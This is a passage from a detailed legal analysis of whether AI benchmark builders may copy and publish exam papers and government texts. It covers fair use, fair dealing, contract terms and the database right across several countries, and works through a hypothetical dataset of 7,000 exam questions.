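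They tested models on another 1,815 questions from a 2013 workbook by Barbri, a commercial test-preparation company, but did not publish them because of copyright concerns. Few builders separate their own private copying from publication as clearly as they do. They did not invoke fair use for their second dataset, Housing Statute QA, which pairs questions about housing law with state statutes. They treat the statutes as public domain, and the organisation that compiled the original questions allows redistribution.

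Dataset builders have more reason to argue fair use in detail when their source is private. Researchers who make a benchmark from a private mathematics competition, for example, cannot say that a government released the problems as a public service, so they might work through the four factors of American fair use instead. They could argue that testing a model differs from running a competition, that they earn nothing from the problems, that they have rewritten the solutions or changed the numbers, and that students will still enter the competition. These arguments concern the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. The researchers would still have to address the creativity of the problems and the fact that they copied them whole.

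The same questions arise for a ministry's exam, but they may seem less pressing because the exam comes from a public body. Builders may often be right to assume that a government that posts documents for free won't mind their reuse. But that assumption is about how the owner will behave, and a court applying an exception would still have to consider the exception's conditions.

*EuraGovExam* (2026), a benchmark of civil service exams from several countries, relies mostly on governments' own reuse terms. The paper names licences for the Japanese, Taiwanese and EU material, and for the Korean exams confirmed to have one. For exams from India's Union Public Service Commission, it names neither a licence nor an exception, and says only that the original pages were cut into questions "without content modification".

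Maheshwari and colleagues, who also used Indian government exams, stress how much they changed the material, whereas *EuraGovExam* stresses that its material is unchanged. Leaving the text intact may avoid a complaint about distortion, but it does not excuse the copying.

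## What do the exceptions for criticism, teaching and research allow?

The laws that dataset papers cite attach conditions to their exceptions for criticism, teaching and research. The SinhalaMMLU paper (Pramodya et al.) and the IndoMMLU paper (Koto et al.) leave out some of these conditions, and a ministry that objected to either dataset would probably cite the omitted conditions first.

### Fair use in Sri Lanka and the United States

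Section 11(1) of the consolidated text from the Parliament of Sri Lanka allows "the fair use of a work" for purposes such as criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research. Section 11(2), which Pramodya and colleagues omit, requires a court to consider four factors when deciding whether a use is fair. The first, purpose, includes whether the use is commercial or for non-profit education. The last, market effect, includes the effect on the work's potential market and value.

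Section 11 follows the wording of section 107 of the US Copyright Act almost exactly. One difference is that under section 107 the factors "shall include" the four listed, so a US court may consider others. Neither section restricts who may rely on it, so companies and universities can both invoke fair use.

Sri Lankan fair use can excuse any of the acts that section 9 reserves to the owner, including adaptation and communication to the public. It could therefore cover uploading as well as downloading. It could also cover changes to the questions, such as those made by Pramodya and colleagues, who had an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a fourth answer option for 44 geography questions that had only three. Fair use does not override the moral rights in section 10, so a question's author may still insist on credit where practicable.

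Section 12 adds several acts that always count as fair use. A "physical person" may make one private copy of a published work for personal purposes, but not of a substantial part of a database. Other provisions allow short quotations and the copying of short extracts for teaching. These are exceptions only to the reproduction right, so they do not cover putting a dataset online. The wording that fair use "shall include" these acts implies that section 11 extends further, but a court might still treat their limits on quantity as a guide to what is fair.

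The Act's rules on performances, recordings and broadcasts give researchers more freedom. Section 21(c), in the official text from the Parliament of Sri Lanka, removes protection from uses "solely for the purpose of face to face teaching activities or for scientific research", with no fairness test. The legislature could have written the same exemption for books and exam papers but chose fair use instead.

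The consolidated text shows no amendments to section 11, but the Parliament of Sri Lanka did add section 12A, a separate exception for copies in formats accessible to people with disabilities. The US Congress last amended section 107 in 1992, to clarify that fair use can extend to unpublished works.

### Indonesia's article 44

Article 44(1)(a), in the Republic of Indonesia's English translation, permits the use, retrieval, reproduction or change of a work "in whole or substantial part" for education, research, scientific writing, report writing, and critique or review of a problem. The user must cite the source in full and must not prejudice the reasonable interests of the author or copyright holder. Koto and colleagues omit the second condition.

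Unlike Sri Lanka's section, article 44 expressly allows the copying of whole works, which is an important advantage for a benchmark builder. It also does not require research to be private or non-commercial. It is less certain that the article covers uploads, because article 43 lists publication, distribution and communication separately from reproduction, and article 44 mentions none of the three. A builder could argue that "use" is broad enough to include them.

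Koto and colleagues do not cite article 43, although two of its provisions may suit IndoMMLU better. Article 43(d) covers the non-commercial production and distribution of copyrighted content through information technology. Article 43(b) concerns publication and reproduction "by or on behalf of the government", unless a law or a notice on the work reserves protection. The translation is unclear about whether this permits only the government's own copying or lets anyone republish government works. The reference to notices makes more sense on the second reading, which would let anyone republish an official exam paper that carried no such notice.

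Indonesia may soon replace all of these provisions. Kuniawan's *Indonesia advances copyright amendment addressing AI-generated works* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives adopted a copyright bill as its own initiative in March 2026. The bill would revoke the 2014 law, according to the law firm SSEK's briefing *Indonesia Proposes Overhaul of Copyright Law with Focus on Digital Content* (2026). Republika's *Baleg DPR* (2026) reports that on 9 November the chair of the House's legislative body was still discussing the draft with government representatives, and wanted a simple framework law with the technical rules in later regulations. Legislators were still pressing for the revision a week later, according to Harian Jogja's *Revisi UU Hak Cipta, DPR Soroti Eksploitasi Seniman di Platform Digital* (2026). The 2014 law therefore still applied in mid-November.

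### Fair dealing in India and the United Kingdom

*Exceptions To Infringement Under Copyright Act, 1957* sets out the Indian provisions. It is a page from DPIIT, the government department responsible for copyright, on a site last updated in July 2026. Section 52(1)(a), which covers any work except a computer program, permits fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research", for criticism or review, and for reporting current events. Under an accompanying explanation, storing a work electronically for these purposes is not infringement. Criticism, unlike research, requires an acknowledgement of the work and its author.

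Maheshwari and colleagues defend IndicParam as fair dealing for non-commercial research and education. Section 52(1)(a) covers research as a form of private or personal use and does not require it to be non-commercial. It does not list education, which has its own provisions elsewhere in section 52. A team that copies UGC-NET papers to its own computers to test models can reasonably argue that its use is private or personal. That argument is much harder to make when the team offers the questions to anyone with an internet connection.

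Section 52(2) extends the exceptions to acts "in relation to the translation" of a literary work. These words clearly cover copying an existing translation where one could copy the original. Whether they also cover making a new translation is open to argument, so builders who translate questions face another uncertainty.

The United Kingdom covers the same purposes in three sections of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which 2014 regulations put into roughly their present form. Section 29 covers non-commercial research and private study. Section 30 covers criticism or review of a work that is already available to the public, and quotation for any purpose if it is no longer than the purpose requires. Section 32 covers illustration for instruction. All three require fair dealing and, generally, an acknowledgement unless this is impossible in practice.

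| Provision | Purposes | Main conditions | Who may rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 107 | Criticism, teaching, research and similar purposes | Fair under four factors and any others the court finds relevant | Anyone |
| Sri Lanka section 11 | The same | Fair under four factors | Anyone |
| Indonesia article 44(1)(a) | Education, research, scientific and report writing, critique | Full citation; no prejudice to the owner's reasonable interests | Anyone |
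| India section 52(1)(a) | Private or personal use including research; criticism; current events | Fair; acknowledgement for criticism | Anyone whose own purpose is on the list |
| India section 52(1)(i) | Instruction and examinations | Reproduction in the course of instruction, or in exam questions and answers | Teachers and pupils; people who set or answer exams |
| UK section 29 | Non-commercial research; private study | Fair; acknowledgement for research | The researcher or student, and within limits a person copying for them |
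| UK section 30 | Criticism, review and quotation | Fair; work already public; acknowledgement | Anyone |
| UK section 32 | Illustration for instruction | Fair; non-commercial; acknowledgement | People giving, receiving or preparing instruction |

### Why a listed purpose is only the start

Under section 107, "the fair use of a copyrighted work" for purposes such as research is not infringement. A research purpose is not enough on its own, because the use must also be fair. The House committee that reported the bill in 1976 considered a specific exemption for educational and scholarly copying and concluded that it was "not justified", according to the committee's notes, which the United States Code prints after the section. The committee also described fair use as an "equitable rule of reason" with no generally applicable definition, so each case depends on its own facts.

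In the United States, copying for research is not always fair use. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a company researcher had photocopied eight articles from a chemistry journal for his files. Although the copying was for research in the ordinary sense, a federal appeals court held that it was not fair use, partly because the company could have bought copies or paid for a licence through an existing scheme.

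Under fair dealing, a court first asks whether the use was for a purpose listed in the statute, then whether it was fair. According to TaxTMI, an Indian tax and legal website, a use for an unlisted purpose ordinarily fails even if it is fair. A use for a listed purpose may still be unfair because the user took too much or competed with the copyright owner. Under fair use, the words "such as" introduce the list, so the purposes are only examples and a use for an unlisted purpose can still qualify. In both systems, a dataset paper that cites only its research purpose has addressed only part of the test.

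### Criticism

Critics need to reproduce some of the work they discuss so that readers can follow. Under any of these laws, an article could quote questions from a ministry's history exam to argue that the exam is biased, or quote a physics question to explain why it has two correct answers.

Builders of exam-based benchmarks seldom comment on the exam itself. They use its questions to test models and treat the official key as correct, so when they cite a statute's whole list of purposes, "criticism" adds little to their case.

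Indian and British law both allow criticism of a work other than the one copied, and computer programs are literary works under copyright law. Researchers who use exam questions to expose a model's faults could therefore argue that they are criticising the program. This argument has some force for an article that prints five questions to show where a model went wrong. It has much less force for the complete file, because readers do not need every question to understand the criticism. The argument is also uncertain because a model's parameters may not be a "work" at all.

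*University of London Press v. University Tutorial Press* (1916), the English case that recognised copyright in exam papers, also dealt with a fair dealing defence. A tutorial company had reprinted the University of London's mathematics papers with criticism and answers. The judge held that republishing a work was not fair dealing just because students would use it for private study, and that adding answers to someone else's questions did not change this. A benchmark of past papers and answer keys contains much the same material. But the company sold its book to students in competition with a publisher that owned the rights. Researchers who give away a file for testing software do not compete in that way, and modern courts would give the difference some weight.

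### Teaching

Exceptions for teaching usually depend on a relationship between a teacher and students. UK section 32 applies only to a person who gives or receives instruction, or prepares to, and the copying must be solely to illustrate that instruction. Setting exam questions counts as instruction, so the exception can protect the examiner who wrote a paper, but not researchers who later collect it.

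India's section 52(1)(i) permits reproduction "by a teacher or a pupil in the course of instruction". The Delhi High Court read these words generously in *University of Oxford v. Rameshwari Photocopy Services* (2016). Three academic publishers had sued the University of Delhi and a photocopying shop on its campus. The shop sold students course packs, which were bound photocopies of the extracts on a reading list, for little more than the cost of copying.

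A single judge dismissed the suit in September 2016. On appeal in December, two judges held that the course of instruction covers the whole process of teaching, including preparation before a lecture and reading after it. They set no percentage limit on copying and asked instead whether the purpose of instruction justified the amount copied. They held that the exception could still apply despite the shop's involvement. The judges sent the case back for trial on whether the extracts were necessary for the courses, but the publishers withdrew in 2017 before the trial took place.

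This case would help a lecturer in Delhi who copied UGC-NET papers for a class on evaluating language models, because a teacher would be copying them for pupils as part of a course. It does not help IndicParam's builders publish the same papers. The exception covers reproduction, not publication, and most people who download the file are not taking a course that the builders teach.

Section 52(1)(h) of the Indian Act permits publishing short passages in a collection for teaching, but its terms exclude most benchmarks. The collection must consist mainly of material without copyright, its title must describe it as intended for instruction, and a publisher may use no more than two passages by the same author in five years. The passages must also come from works that were "not themselves published for such use", which excludes textbooks.

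In 1976, groups representing American educators, authors and publishers agreed on informal guidance for teachers, which the House committee reprinted. It describes copying that all sides accepted as fair. For example, a teacher may make copies of a complete article of less than 2,500 words for a class if there is no time to ask for permission. The agreement forbids copying from "consumable" works, including standardized tests, test booklets and answer sheets, and copying that replaces an anthology or compilation.

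A rights holder would cite both prohibitions against an exam benchmark, but their effect is limited because the agreement states only the minimum of educational fair use and acknowledges that other copying may be fair. The ban is also meant to prevent lost sales, as when a school photocopies a workbook instead of buying one for each pupil. That concern applies to some exams, but not to a ten-year-old paper that a ministry gives away, because researchers who copy it aren't replacing a sale.

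### Research

Of the permitted purposes, research suits a benchmark best, but the statutes qualify it differently. Indonesia's article 44 lists research without qualification. Section 107 and its Sri Lankan counterpart do too, but they make commercial character a factor in whether a use is fair. India ties research to private or personal use, and the United Kingdom requires a non-commercial purpose. A company that tests its own product before launch may satisfy the Indian wording more easily than the British.

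The best-known broad interpretation of "research" comes from the Supreme Court of Canada in *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004). Legal publishers sued the Law Society because its Toronto library photocopied judgments, articles and textbook extracts for lawyers on request. The Court unanimously held that the copying was fair dealing, which it described as a right of users. It also held that "research" should be given a large and liberal interpretation that is not restricted to private or non-commercial work, so a lawyer who reads a case to advise a paying client is doing research.

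The Court assessed fairness by the purpose, character and amount of the dealing, the available alternatives, the nature of the work and the effect of the dealing on the work. The library did well because, under its policy, staff made single copies for stated purposes such as research and referred requests for more than about 5% of a book to a senior librarian. On character, the Court observed that distributing multiple copies widely tends to be unfair, while making one copy for a specific legitimate purpose tends to be fair.

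CCH therefore supports a research group that keeps exam papers on its own server more strongly than one that uploads them. It may also support a dataset builder who releases questions only to named researchers for a stated project. The Law Society did not have to prove what each lawyer did with each copy, because it could rely on its library's general practice, and a builder who restricts access this way is acting somewhat like that library. A builder who offers the questions for public download has no comparable control over who copies them or why.

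British law has been stricter about whose research counts. In *Sillitoe v. McGraw-Hill* (1983), a publisher of study notes for school literature exams argued that its extracts from the set books served students' private study. The court rejected the argument because the publisher was not itself studying anything. Under a related rule now in section 29, copying on behalf of a researcher is not fair dealing if the people doing it know, or have reason to believe, that it will supply substantially the same material to several people at about the same time for much the same purpose.

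Dataset builders who run models on the questions and report the scores are doing their own research, but when they upload the file so that other laboratories can run their models, they are relying largely on research that others will do. A court that followed *Sillitoe* might accept the first use and reject the second, while a court that followed *CCH* would have more room to accept both. Builders can reply that publishing data is part of good scientific practice because it lets others check the results. This argument is serious under an open-ended fair use provision but weaker where the statute uses the word "private".

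### The three-step test

International law limits how broad a national exception can be. The Berne Convention's three-step test allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice the author. The test originally covered only the reproduction right, but Article 13 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, applies nearly the same test to all the exclusive rights in copyright, including those that an upload affects.

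In 2000 a WTO panel applied article 13 to an American exemption that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying. It interpreted "certain special cases" to mean that an exception must be clearly defined and narrow in scope. The exemption failed, in part because it covered most of the country's bars and restaurants. The panel took "normal exploitation" to include the ways owners ordinarily earn money from a right and the ways they are likely to in future.

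Some scholars doubt that fair use can be a "certain special case" because it is so open-ended. Its defenders answer that courts narrow it through decisions on particular facts, and that the effect on the market is already one of the factors they weigh. No WTO panel has ruled on the question.

The test binds states, so a ministry cannot normally sue a dataset builder for breaching TRIPS, but the test can still affect the builder's case in two ways. First, legislatures sometimes copy it into their statutes. Sri Lanka did so in section 12(2)(e), which withdraws permission for a private copy that would "conflict with a normal exploitation of the work", and Indonesia's protection of "reasonable interests" resembles the last step. Second, courts may interpret a vague exception so that it complies with the treaties. Indonesia's article 43(d) is an obvious candidate for this because, taken literally,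 it would let anyone post a new film online if they made no money from it.

The test often has little effect on public-sector documents. A government that releases past papers for free does not normally earn revenue from them, so a research copy can hardly conflict with its sales. The Berne Convention's minimum standards apply only to foreign works, so Sri Lanka could even allow unlimited copying of its own ministry's exams within the country. The test matters more for a commercial poem or photograph inside an exam paper, because that work may have a foreign author and its own market.

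### Can website terms remove an exception?

A ministry's website may have terms of use that forbid bulk downloading or republishing. These terms do not change the copyright statute, but they may create a contract. If the dataset builder has agreed to them, the ministry can argue that copying breaches the contract even when copyright law allows it.

American law often permits this argument, because fair use is a defence to infringement and does not automatically excuse a breach of contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that prohibited commercial use of a telephone directory on disk, even though it assumed that the listings had no copyright. Other courts have been less willing to let contracts restrict copying, so the result can depend on which court hears the case. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court held that federal copyright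 law displaced a website's contract claim over copied song lyrics, because the claim was essentially about reproduction.

The website owner must also show that the builder agreed to the terms. Clicking a button marked "I agree" is usually enough. A link to the terms at the bottom of a page is often not enough unless the user knew about them or the site displayed them prominently. Even a valid contract normally binds only the parties to it. A laboratory that downloads the questions from Hugging Face has made no agreement with the ministry, though it would still have to answer any copyright claim.

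In the United Kingdom, a contract term is unenforceable to the extent that it purports to prevent non-commercial research or private study under section 29, quotation under section 30, or illustration for instruction under section 32. The separate exception for criticism and review does not have this protection, but a critic can usually rely on the quotation exception instead. A dataset builder must still meet the conditions of the exception, so these rules do not help if publishing an entire set of exam papers is not fair dealing.

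European Union law is more selective about which exceptions override contract terms. Article 7 of the 2019 copyright directive overrides terms that conflict with the directive's exceptions for text and data mining by research organisations, for digital teaching and for the preservation of cultural heritage. Digital teaching must take place under the responsibility of an educational establishment, either on its premises or on a secure network for its own students and staff, so the teaching exception does not cover a public benchmark. EU law does not generally protect the older exceptions for research and criticism against contract terms, although some member states do.

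Section 11 of Sri Lanka's Act, article 44 of Indonesia's law and section 52(1)(a) of India's Act contain no rule on whether a contract can override their exceptions. In those countries, a dataset builder who has accepted restrictive terms has to rely on general contract law to escape them.

### The European database right

Under the 1996 European database directive, the maker of a database can prevent others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it if the maker invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. This right lasts 15 years and does not depend on copyright. The maker of a collection of court judgments may therefore hold a database right even where each judgment is free to copy.

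The database right is a poor fit for exam papers. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice held that the right protects investment in finding and collecting existing data, but not in creating new data. Examination boards spend most of their money on writing questions. A private website that gathers and checks thousands of papers from different boards has a better claim, and a dataset builder who copies it may infringe its database right even if the exams raise no copyright problem. The directive lets member states permit extraction for non-commercial scientific research, but that exception does not cover making the contents available to the public.

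In the EU, Article 1(6) of the 2019 open data directive also forbids public bodies to use the database right to prevent the reuse of documents that the directive covers, or to restrict it more than the directive allows. This matters most for official registers, statistics and legal databases. The directive excludes documents in which third parties hold intellectual property rights and documents held by schools. It also leaves copyright in place, so a dataset builder who copies a protected report from a ministry's database still needs a licence or a copyright exception for the text.

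The EU right belongs only to makers with a sufficient connection to the EU, such as nationals, residents and companies established there, so Sri Lanka's education ministry cannot claim it over e-thaksalawa. Sri Lankan law instead protects a database through copyright, and only if the selection, coordination or arrangement of its contents is original.

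## Is publishing a benchmark built from government documents fair use?

Suppose a university team copies 7,000 multiple-choice questions and their official answers from a state education department's past exam papers. The department posts the papers online for free but has not licensed anyone to republish them. The team tests several AI models on the questions, then uploads the whole set to a public hosting site. SinhalaMMLU is a real dataset of similar size and type.

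The team's position depends on the four fair use factors in both the United States and Sri Lanka, although American decisions do not bind Sri Lankan courts. None of the leading fair use cases concerns an AI benchmark. The closest ones, about printed exams and building standards, support different conclusions. The team would have to prove fair use, because it is a defence.

### Copying, testing and publishing

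A court would judge each of the team's uses separately. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court assessed purpose objectively, by looking at what the user does with the work. The team therefore cannot justify every step just by calling the project research.

Private copying is the easiest step to defend. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), a federal appeals court held that a company could store students' full essays to check later essays for plagiarism. The company had not changed the essays, but it used them for comparison and did not offer them for reading. The team's private file is similar because its software uses the questions to measure a model, and no pupil receives them.

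Running the benchmark adds little risk because the additional copies serve the same purpose. If an outside company runs the model, the risk also depends on whether that company keeps the questions or trains on them.

Publishing the full set is the hardest step to defend as research. The team already has its results, and the upload gives the text to pupils, test-preparation companies and AI developers as well as other researchers. Allowing other scientists to check the results is a good reason to give researchers access, but a weaker reason to give everyone access. British guidance from the University of Nottingham is stricter still, telling students and researchers that the UK research exception lets them make a single copy of a short extract, which they may not share.

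### The purpose of the use

The team's best argument is that a benchmark uses exam questions for a different purpose, to measure software rather than grade pupils. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda et al., 2025) makes the same argument about problems from a university mathematics competition. Two recent appeals court rulings support the view that republishing a text word for word can be a transformative use.

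Both rulings involve ASTM International, a non-profit that writes and sells technical standards. A building law may require steel piles to meet a named ASTM standard without printing the standard, a practice lawyers call incorporation by reference. A builder then has to look elsewhere to find out what the law requires.

Public.Resource.Org, the nonprofit that won the Georgia code case, posted hundreds of standards online without permission. ASTM and two other standards organisations sued in 2013. They won at first, but an appeals court sent the case back for the trial court to consider fair use more fully. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the trial court then reviewed each standard. It held that posting those incorporated into law was fair use and that posting the others was infringement. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed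 that posting 184 incorporated standards was fair use.

The appeals court reasoned that the organisations publish standards to set out best practice, whereas Public.Resource.Org publishes them to show what the law is. Consistent with that purpose, it posted standards that the organisations had replaced or withdrawn if those standards were still part of the law.

A second appeals court applied this reasoning to a for-profit company in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.* (2026). UpCodes runs an online library of building codes that anyone with a free account can read. Paying customers get extra tools, including AI tools. In 2024 it began posting ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium. The International Building Code refers to all ten, and Philadelphia and other places have adopted that code as law. Judge Restrepo, writing for the court, found that UpCodes was likely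 to succeed with its fair use defence. The ruling is preliminary because the court was deciding only whether to order UpCodes to take the standards down before trial.

The benchmark team would rely on Restrepo's statement that the first factor is about purpose and "not merely expressive similarity". Under that reading, its use could be transformative even if it left every question unchanged. Being non-commercial would also help the team, although in the UpCodes case Restrepo thought the commercial question did "little to help either party".

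The department has two good replies. First, an exam and a benchmark have fairly similar purposes, since the same history question can be used to test whether a person or a model knows history. Second, a published file of questions and answers is as useful to a pupil revising for the exam as the original papers are. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), which Restrepo distinguished from the UpCodes case, another appeals court rejected fair use for free digital copies of books because they served the same purpose as the originals, which was to let people read them.

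UpCodes also needed to copy because, as Restrepo pointed out, nobody can make the law available without copying its text. The team lacks that reason because it can write its own questions to test whether a model understands photosynthesis, although real exam papers come with official answers, a known difficulty and sometimes pupils' results for comparison.

Rights holders dispute the UpCodes ruling. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the court confused the company's stated mission with the actual purpose of its use. Restrepo had anticipated this objection and relied on what UpCodes does. UpCodes posts only standards that are part of a law, shows the version that the law adopted and makes users choose a jurisdiction before reading one.

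A benchmark's builders can more credibly claim a different purpose from the original if they publish the questions in a form suited to testing software and limit who can download them. If the same file also appears on a revision website with the builders' approval, a court has less reason to accept that its purpose is research.

The first factor therefore favours the team on private copying and testing. On publication it could go either way.

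### The nature of the work

Fair use is easier to establish for factual works than for fiction, and many exam questions are factual and short. One sample question that Pramodya and colleagues print asks which of four writers produced a certain book of poetry, and that can be worded in only a few ways. Another lists five events from ancient Sri Lankan history and asks which two belong to the reign of King Vasabha. The examiner made more choices in writing the second question, because it required picking the events and combining them into plausible wrong answers.

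Copyright can protect even short, factual questions. In *University of London Press v. University Tutorial Press* (1916), an English case in which a publisher's fair dealing defence failed, the dispute was over mathematics papers that two examiners, Lodge and Jackson, had set for the University of London's entrance exam. The publisher objected that the examiners had drawn on knowledge common to all mathematicians and had spent little time on the questions. The judge, Peterson, replied that a work doesn't need original ideas to have copyright, as long as its author didn't copy it from another work. If using common knowledge ruled out copyright, he said, only historians who discovered new facts could hold copyright in their books. Sinha's *Case study* quotes Peterson's "rough practical test that what is worth copying is prima facie worth protecting".

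The case also shows that an exam authority may not own its exams. Lodge and Jackson received a lump sum, worked when they liked and had regular jobs elsewhere, so Peterson held that they were not the university's employees and were the first owners of the copyright in their papers. The University of London Press, which had acquired the university's rights, won on those papers because both men had joined the lawsuit. Its claim to papers by other examiners failed because it could not prove ownership, according to CIPIL, an intellectual property research centre at the University of Cambridge. A benchmark builder who gets a ministry's permission should therefore ask who wrote the questions and on what terms.

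Indian courts have accepted that exam papers can be literary works, as the Allahabad High Court did for a state board's papers in *Agarwala Publishing House v. Board of High School and Intermediate Education* (1967). But the Delhi High Court doubted that mathematics exercises were creative enough for copyright in *Chancellor Masters and Scholars of the University of Oxford v. Narendera Publishing House* (2008). Oxford University Press had sued over guidebooks that reproduced the exercises from its school textbook and added worked solutions. Its lawyer cited the 1916 case, according to the copy of the judgment on the legal database Legitquest, but the court refused a temporary injunction. It thought that the step-by-step solutions made the guidebooks a fair use even if the exercises were protected.

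This somewhat helps builders of Indian benchmarks, particularly in mathematics. It helps less with benchmarks that add only an answer key, since the letter "C" after a question adds much less than a worked solution.

In another Delhi dispute over guidebooks, a court accepted the broader argument that once a university prescribes a textbook, its exercises and answer keys count as exam questions, so India's exception for reproducing works in exams applies. *Syndicate Of The Press Of The University vs B.D. Bhandari & Anr* (2011), available on Indian Kanoon, is an appeal from that ruling. The court's reading would extend a rule for examiners to commercial publishers, and a builder should not rely on a ruling that was under appeal.

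In the American example, the second factor probably favours the team slightly. The questions are mostly factual, and the department has already published them. Courts rarely decide a case on this factor alone.

### The amount taken

The team has copied thousands of complete questions. The American case closest to these facts is *Chicago Board of Education v. Substance, Inc.* (2003). George Schmidt, a Chicago teacher, edited a newspaper for teachers called *Substance*. In 1999 he published six of the city's new standardised tests in full to show readers why he thought they were bad, and the school board sued. The tests were secure, meaning teachers had to collect every copy after the exam and were not allowed to make their own.

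Judge Posner, writing for the appeals court, accepted that Schmidt was entitled to criticise the tests and quote from them, and that copying an entire work can be fair if it is necessary. But he said a copier may take "no more than is reasonably necessary" for a proper aim, though judges should not apply this limit with a heavy hand. Schmidt had published six tests out of at most 44 without explaining why he needed whole tests. Posner asked what purpose quoting the good questions served, and the court ruled against Schmidt.

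A benchmark team can justify how much it copies better than Schmidt did. It needs the good questions in full, because changing their wording would change what the test measures. Using more questions also makes the score more precise. If a model gets about half the answers right, the standard error of its score is roughly the square root of 0.25 divided by the number of questions. The 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 questions, and just over 1 point with 7,000. A benchmark that reports separate scores for 30 subjects needs thousands of questions to have even 200 or so in each.

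This justifies copying the questions for a private test. It is a weaker justification for publishing them, because others can check the team's work without a public copy of the full set. The team could publish a sample and let other laboratories submit models for testing on the rest. By contrast, Public.Resource.Org could post whole standards because the law had incorporated whole standards, and people need the whole of a rule they must obey.

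The fraction taken also depends on what counts as the work. If it is the exam paper, the team may have copied only part, because a paper can include essays, diagrams and other questions that a multiple-choice benchmark leaves out. If each question is a separate work, the team has copied 7,000 works whole. Posner reasoned that there can be no absolute ban on copying whole works, because the Chicago board could have copyrighted its questions one by one, so that quoting one question would copy an entire work. Similarly, a judge in the English case *Hubbard v. Vosper* suggested that taking the whole of a short work might sometimes be fair for criticism or review, according to a set of model answers from Oxford University Press.

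### The effect on the market or value

Schmidt argued that he had not harmed any market because the Chicago board never intended to sell its tests. Posner thought this was true but irrelevant, because Schmidt was destroying the tests' value. The board had planned to reuse some questions. Reuse saves the cost of writing new ones and shows whether a question is well designed, since results that vary widely from year to year suggest that pupils are guessing.

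The board's lawyer said the leak cost $400,000 and caused a year's delay, according to Education Week (2004). The board had asked for $1.4 million in damages, but the trial court awarded it $500.

Posner also reasoned that if seven more teachers each published six tests, the board could never use any of its questions again. Courts apply this reasoning to fair use generally, so a benchmark team must show that posting exam papers would be fair even if everyone could do it.

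Most of this harm disappears if the state has released the papers itself and doesn't reuse the questions, because pupils already have the exam. In *Institute of Chartered Accountants of India v. Shaunak H. Satya* (2011), a freedom-of-information case, India's Supreme Court reasoned that disclosing an exam's questions and model answers beforehand would harm other candidates, but that this objection may no longer apply after the exam. The court did not decide whether anyone could republish the papers.

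Some exam authorities earn money from old papers. CIPIL reports that in 1916 the University of London Press regarded publishing them as a profitable business. If a department sells past papers, or licenses a publisher to print them in revision books, a free file of the same questions and answers could take some of those sales. Pupils may prefer a properly laid-out booklet to a table of records, but a company that makes a revision app could load the file directly instead of paying for a licence.

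An exam authority could also argue that it has lost the chance to license its papers to AI companies. Courts are wary of this argument because it can be circular, since an owner can always claim to have lost the fee for the very use in dispute. The argument is stronger if such licences already exist, because a department that has sold its question bank to one AI developer can point to a real price. A department would find it harder to show one after giving its papers away for ten years.

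UpCodes gave away complete copies of standards that ASTM sells, and Restrepo accepted that these copies could replace purchases. But ASTM had updated nine of the ten standards, and sales of the old versions had fallen sharply afterward. ASTM earned about 70% of its revenue from selling standards, but it hadn't shown how much came from standards that were part of the law. Restrepo therefore thought the harm looked limited and treated the fourth factor as evenly balanced. Past papers written for an abandoned syllabus may have similarly little commercial value.

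The court also weighed the public benefit of free access to the law against the risk that ASTM would lose the money it needs to write new standards. Restrepo said courts need not always consider public benefits under this factor. A team could still argue that its benchmark helps improve AI models in a language that few other tests cover. Publishing the benchmark would not stop the department from writing exams, because it has to examine next year's pupils.

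### Which facts would change the result

If the exam papers are free, published and not reused by the state, the team would probably win on private copying and testing. It also has a reasonable case for publication, because the fourth factor (market effect) favours it and the second (the nature of the work) may slightly favour it too. However, it would have to persuade a court that posting the full set serves a different purpose from the exam, and that it needed to post so much. Publication would still be a legal risk, because no court has ruled on a similar enough case.

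Small changes in the facts could matter more than any general statement about research.

| Fact | Private copying and testing | Publishing the full set |
|---|---|---|
| The state reuses the questions | Still defensible if the file stays secret | Much weaker, as in the Chicago case |
| The state or its licensee sells past papers | Somewhat weaker, since the team could buy them | Much weaker |
| The state never released the papers | Weaker | Much weaker |
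| The papers contain other people's poems or photographs | Little change | Weaker for those items |
| The team sells the benchmark | Somewhat weaker | Weaker |
| Only approved researchers can download the set | No change | Stronger |
| The team leaves out the answers | No change | Slightly stronger |

Zheng and colleagues restricted access to Bar Exam QA's answer options in this way "in the interest of responsible practice".

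### Rewritten questions and added answers

Changing a question can reduce a dataset builder's legal risk, but it can also trigger the owner's adaptation right. Restrepo explains that an adaptation may transform the original work without being different enough to count as transformative. A Tamil translation of a Sinhala exam, for example, changes all the words but may serve exactly the same purpose.

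SinhalaMMLU added answer options to 44 questions, which would hardly affect a fair use judgment about the whole dataset. A team that paraphrased all 7,000 questions to stop models from recognising them would have more to justify. Fair use can cover adaptation as well as copying, but the team would need to explain why the test required new wording.

A team that takes only the facts and writes its own questions needs no copyright exception. Cases between this and copying questions outright are harder, such as when the team keeps an examiner's scenario and changes only the names and numbers.

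### A statute or gazette instead of an exam paper

Now suppose the team collects statutes and regulations from an official gazette, writes 7,000 questions about them and publishes the questions with the texts. The team owns the questions, so it could need a legal basis only for publishing the texts. In many countries it needs none, because official legal texts have no copyright there.

If the texts do have copyright, fair use is much easier to argue in the United States than it is for exams:

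- The purpose is closer to that of Public.Resource.Org and UpCodes, at least if the dataset presents the documents as law and identifies the jurisdiction and version.
- A legal text is near the edge of what copyright protects. Restrepo thought that ASTM's standards had moved further towards that edge once they became part of the law.
- The team can justify copying a whole law, since a reader may need every part of it to understand one rule. UpCodes was even allowed to keep the optional appendices to the standards. One steel standard sets a limit on how thin a pipe wall may be, and the reader has to consult a table in its appendix to find the actual figure.
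- Most governments do not depend on selling copies of their laws, and they would go on legislating without the income.

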